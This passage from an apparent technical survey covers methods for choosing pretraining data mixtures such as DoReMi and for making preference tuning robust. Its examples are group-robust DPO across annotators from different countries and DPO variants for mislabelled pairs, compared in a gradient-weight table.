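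Starting from the wrong mixture can raise the loss considerably. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares three versions of DoReMi, which apparently differ in their reference mixture. At the largest training budget, the loss on a set of mathematics problems was 1.46 and 1.47 for two of them and 2.42 for the version labelled "uniform". Training a reference model on equal shares repeats small sources many times, so the model fits them closely, which would lead the proxy to give those sources too much weight.

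DoReMi has been steadier than some other methods in unusual conditions. In a second test by Yuan and colleagues, built around computer code and company emails, it scored 38.2%, against 37.7% for hand-picked proportions and 33.2% for the method of Liu and colleagues. However, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers still regard sampling sources equally, or in proportion to their size, as strong baselines. Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

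### Preference tuning for different groups of people

After pretraining, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

The loss on one pair is −log u, where

u = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

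The margin m is a constant times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer and how much it has raised that of the rejected one. So u is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice. The frozen copy measures how far the model has moved. Unlike DoReMi's reference model, it does not correct for choices that are inherently hard to predict.

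Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to this loss, with groups of annotators such as people from different countries. The group weights follow the usual update, except that the program first multiplies each loss by n/n_g, where n is the number of pairs and n_g is the number from that group, to make up for drawing small groups less often. The method gives more weight to groups with large losses. One line of the paper omits the minus sign from the loss, which would reverse this effect, but the objective and the description make the intention clear.

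They tested it on the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. In each preference pair, the chosen answer was the most popular one in that country and the rejected answer was a random alternative. The prompt named the country, so the model could learn different answers for different groups. The baseline was IPO, a method related to DPO that uses squared error to stop the margin from growing too large.

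The paper's charts show that, over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than IPO on the worst group, and smaller differences between countries. Groups 2 and 5 did worst at the start and received extra weight. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, they are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a lack of data would not explain its high loss.

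Simulations with 300 preference pairs and two groups support the same interpretation. When the groups differed only in size, weighting them by size alone performed almost as well as the worst-case method. When they differed only in how hard their preferences were to learn, weighting by size had no effect, but the worst-case method still helped. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

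Neither test used people's actual choices between two answers, which are noisier. A group with noisier choices could keep gaining weight, as in group DRO for classification, and the method has no reference loss to subtract.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same objective to reasoning problems grouped by difficulty. It minimises the loss on the worst group, so training emphasises hard problems. Problems that are beyond the model's ability or have wrong answer keys could keep their group's weight high without teaching the model anything.

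### Wrong preference labels

Several other methods called robust are meant to handle wrong preference labels, but not all of them discount large losses. The table compares how strongly one pair pushes its margin up under each method, for three values of u. A low u means a large loss, which could come from a wrong label or an annotator with unusual tastes. The tilted rows omit the rescaling that makes weights sum to 1, so only ratios within those rows matter.

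| Objective | u = 0.9 | u = 0.6 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| DPO with tilt t = 1 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 9.00 |
| DPO with tilt t = −1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Noise-corrected DPO, 20% wrong labels | 0.43 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| Worst case over labels, up to 20% reversed | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Negative tilt is the only one of the four changes to DPO that makes a large-loss pair influence the model's updates less than a pair the model is unsure about.

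The noise-corrected loss appears under the name "robust DPO" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It assumes that each recorded choice has the same probability r of being reversed, and equals

[(1 − r) × loss on the recorded choice − r × loss on the opposite choice] / (1 − 2r).

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives a push of (1 − u) + r/(1 − 2r), so the correction adds the same constant to every pair. At r = 0.2 the constant is one third, and a pair with u = 0.1 pushes 2.8 times as hard as one with u = 0.9, compared with 9 times under DPO. Large losses count for less relative to small ones, but the push from a wrong label is stronger than under DPO.

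The correction works by averaging over many similar pairs. The extra pushes from correct and reversed choices cancel in the right proportion, so the expected gradient matches the one from clean labels. But a large model can fit each pair separately, and then the pushes don't cancel. The push on each pair never falls below r/(1 − 2r), so the model can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin on wrong labels. The formula also requires a value for r and treats every pair as equally error-prone, although people probably disagree most when two answers are close in quality.

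*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead takes the worst case over the preference labels alone, keeping the prompts and answers fixed. It argues that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers but is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about what people prefer. This is a reason to use an uncertainty set that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

The last row of the table shows a simple version of this idea, in which the worst case can reverse a recorded choice with probability up to 0.2. If the model already ranks the recorded choice higher, a reversal raises the loss, so the worst case includes it and the push drops by 0.2. If the model ranks it lower, a reversal would lower the loss, so the worst case keeps the recorded label and the push is unchanged. This method therefore stresses pairs with large losses.

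It can still limit the harm from wrong labels, but later in training. The push reaches zero at u = 0.8, so training stops before the model becomes certain, even on labels it could memorise. *TPO* (2026), which measures changes in the labels by Wasserstein distance, similarly proves that its label-level worst case, unlike DPO, does not make the margin grow without limit.

*TPO* also takes the worst case over prompts and over the weights of groups. It gives more weight to groups with large losses, and its treatment of labels caps the margin, which limits how far training goes on any single pair. A group with many wrong labels could still get too much weight, because the cap does not distinguish groups that training has neglected from groups with noisy labels.
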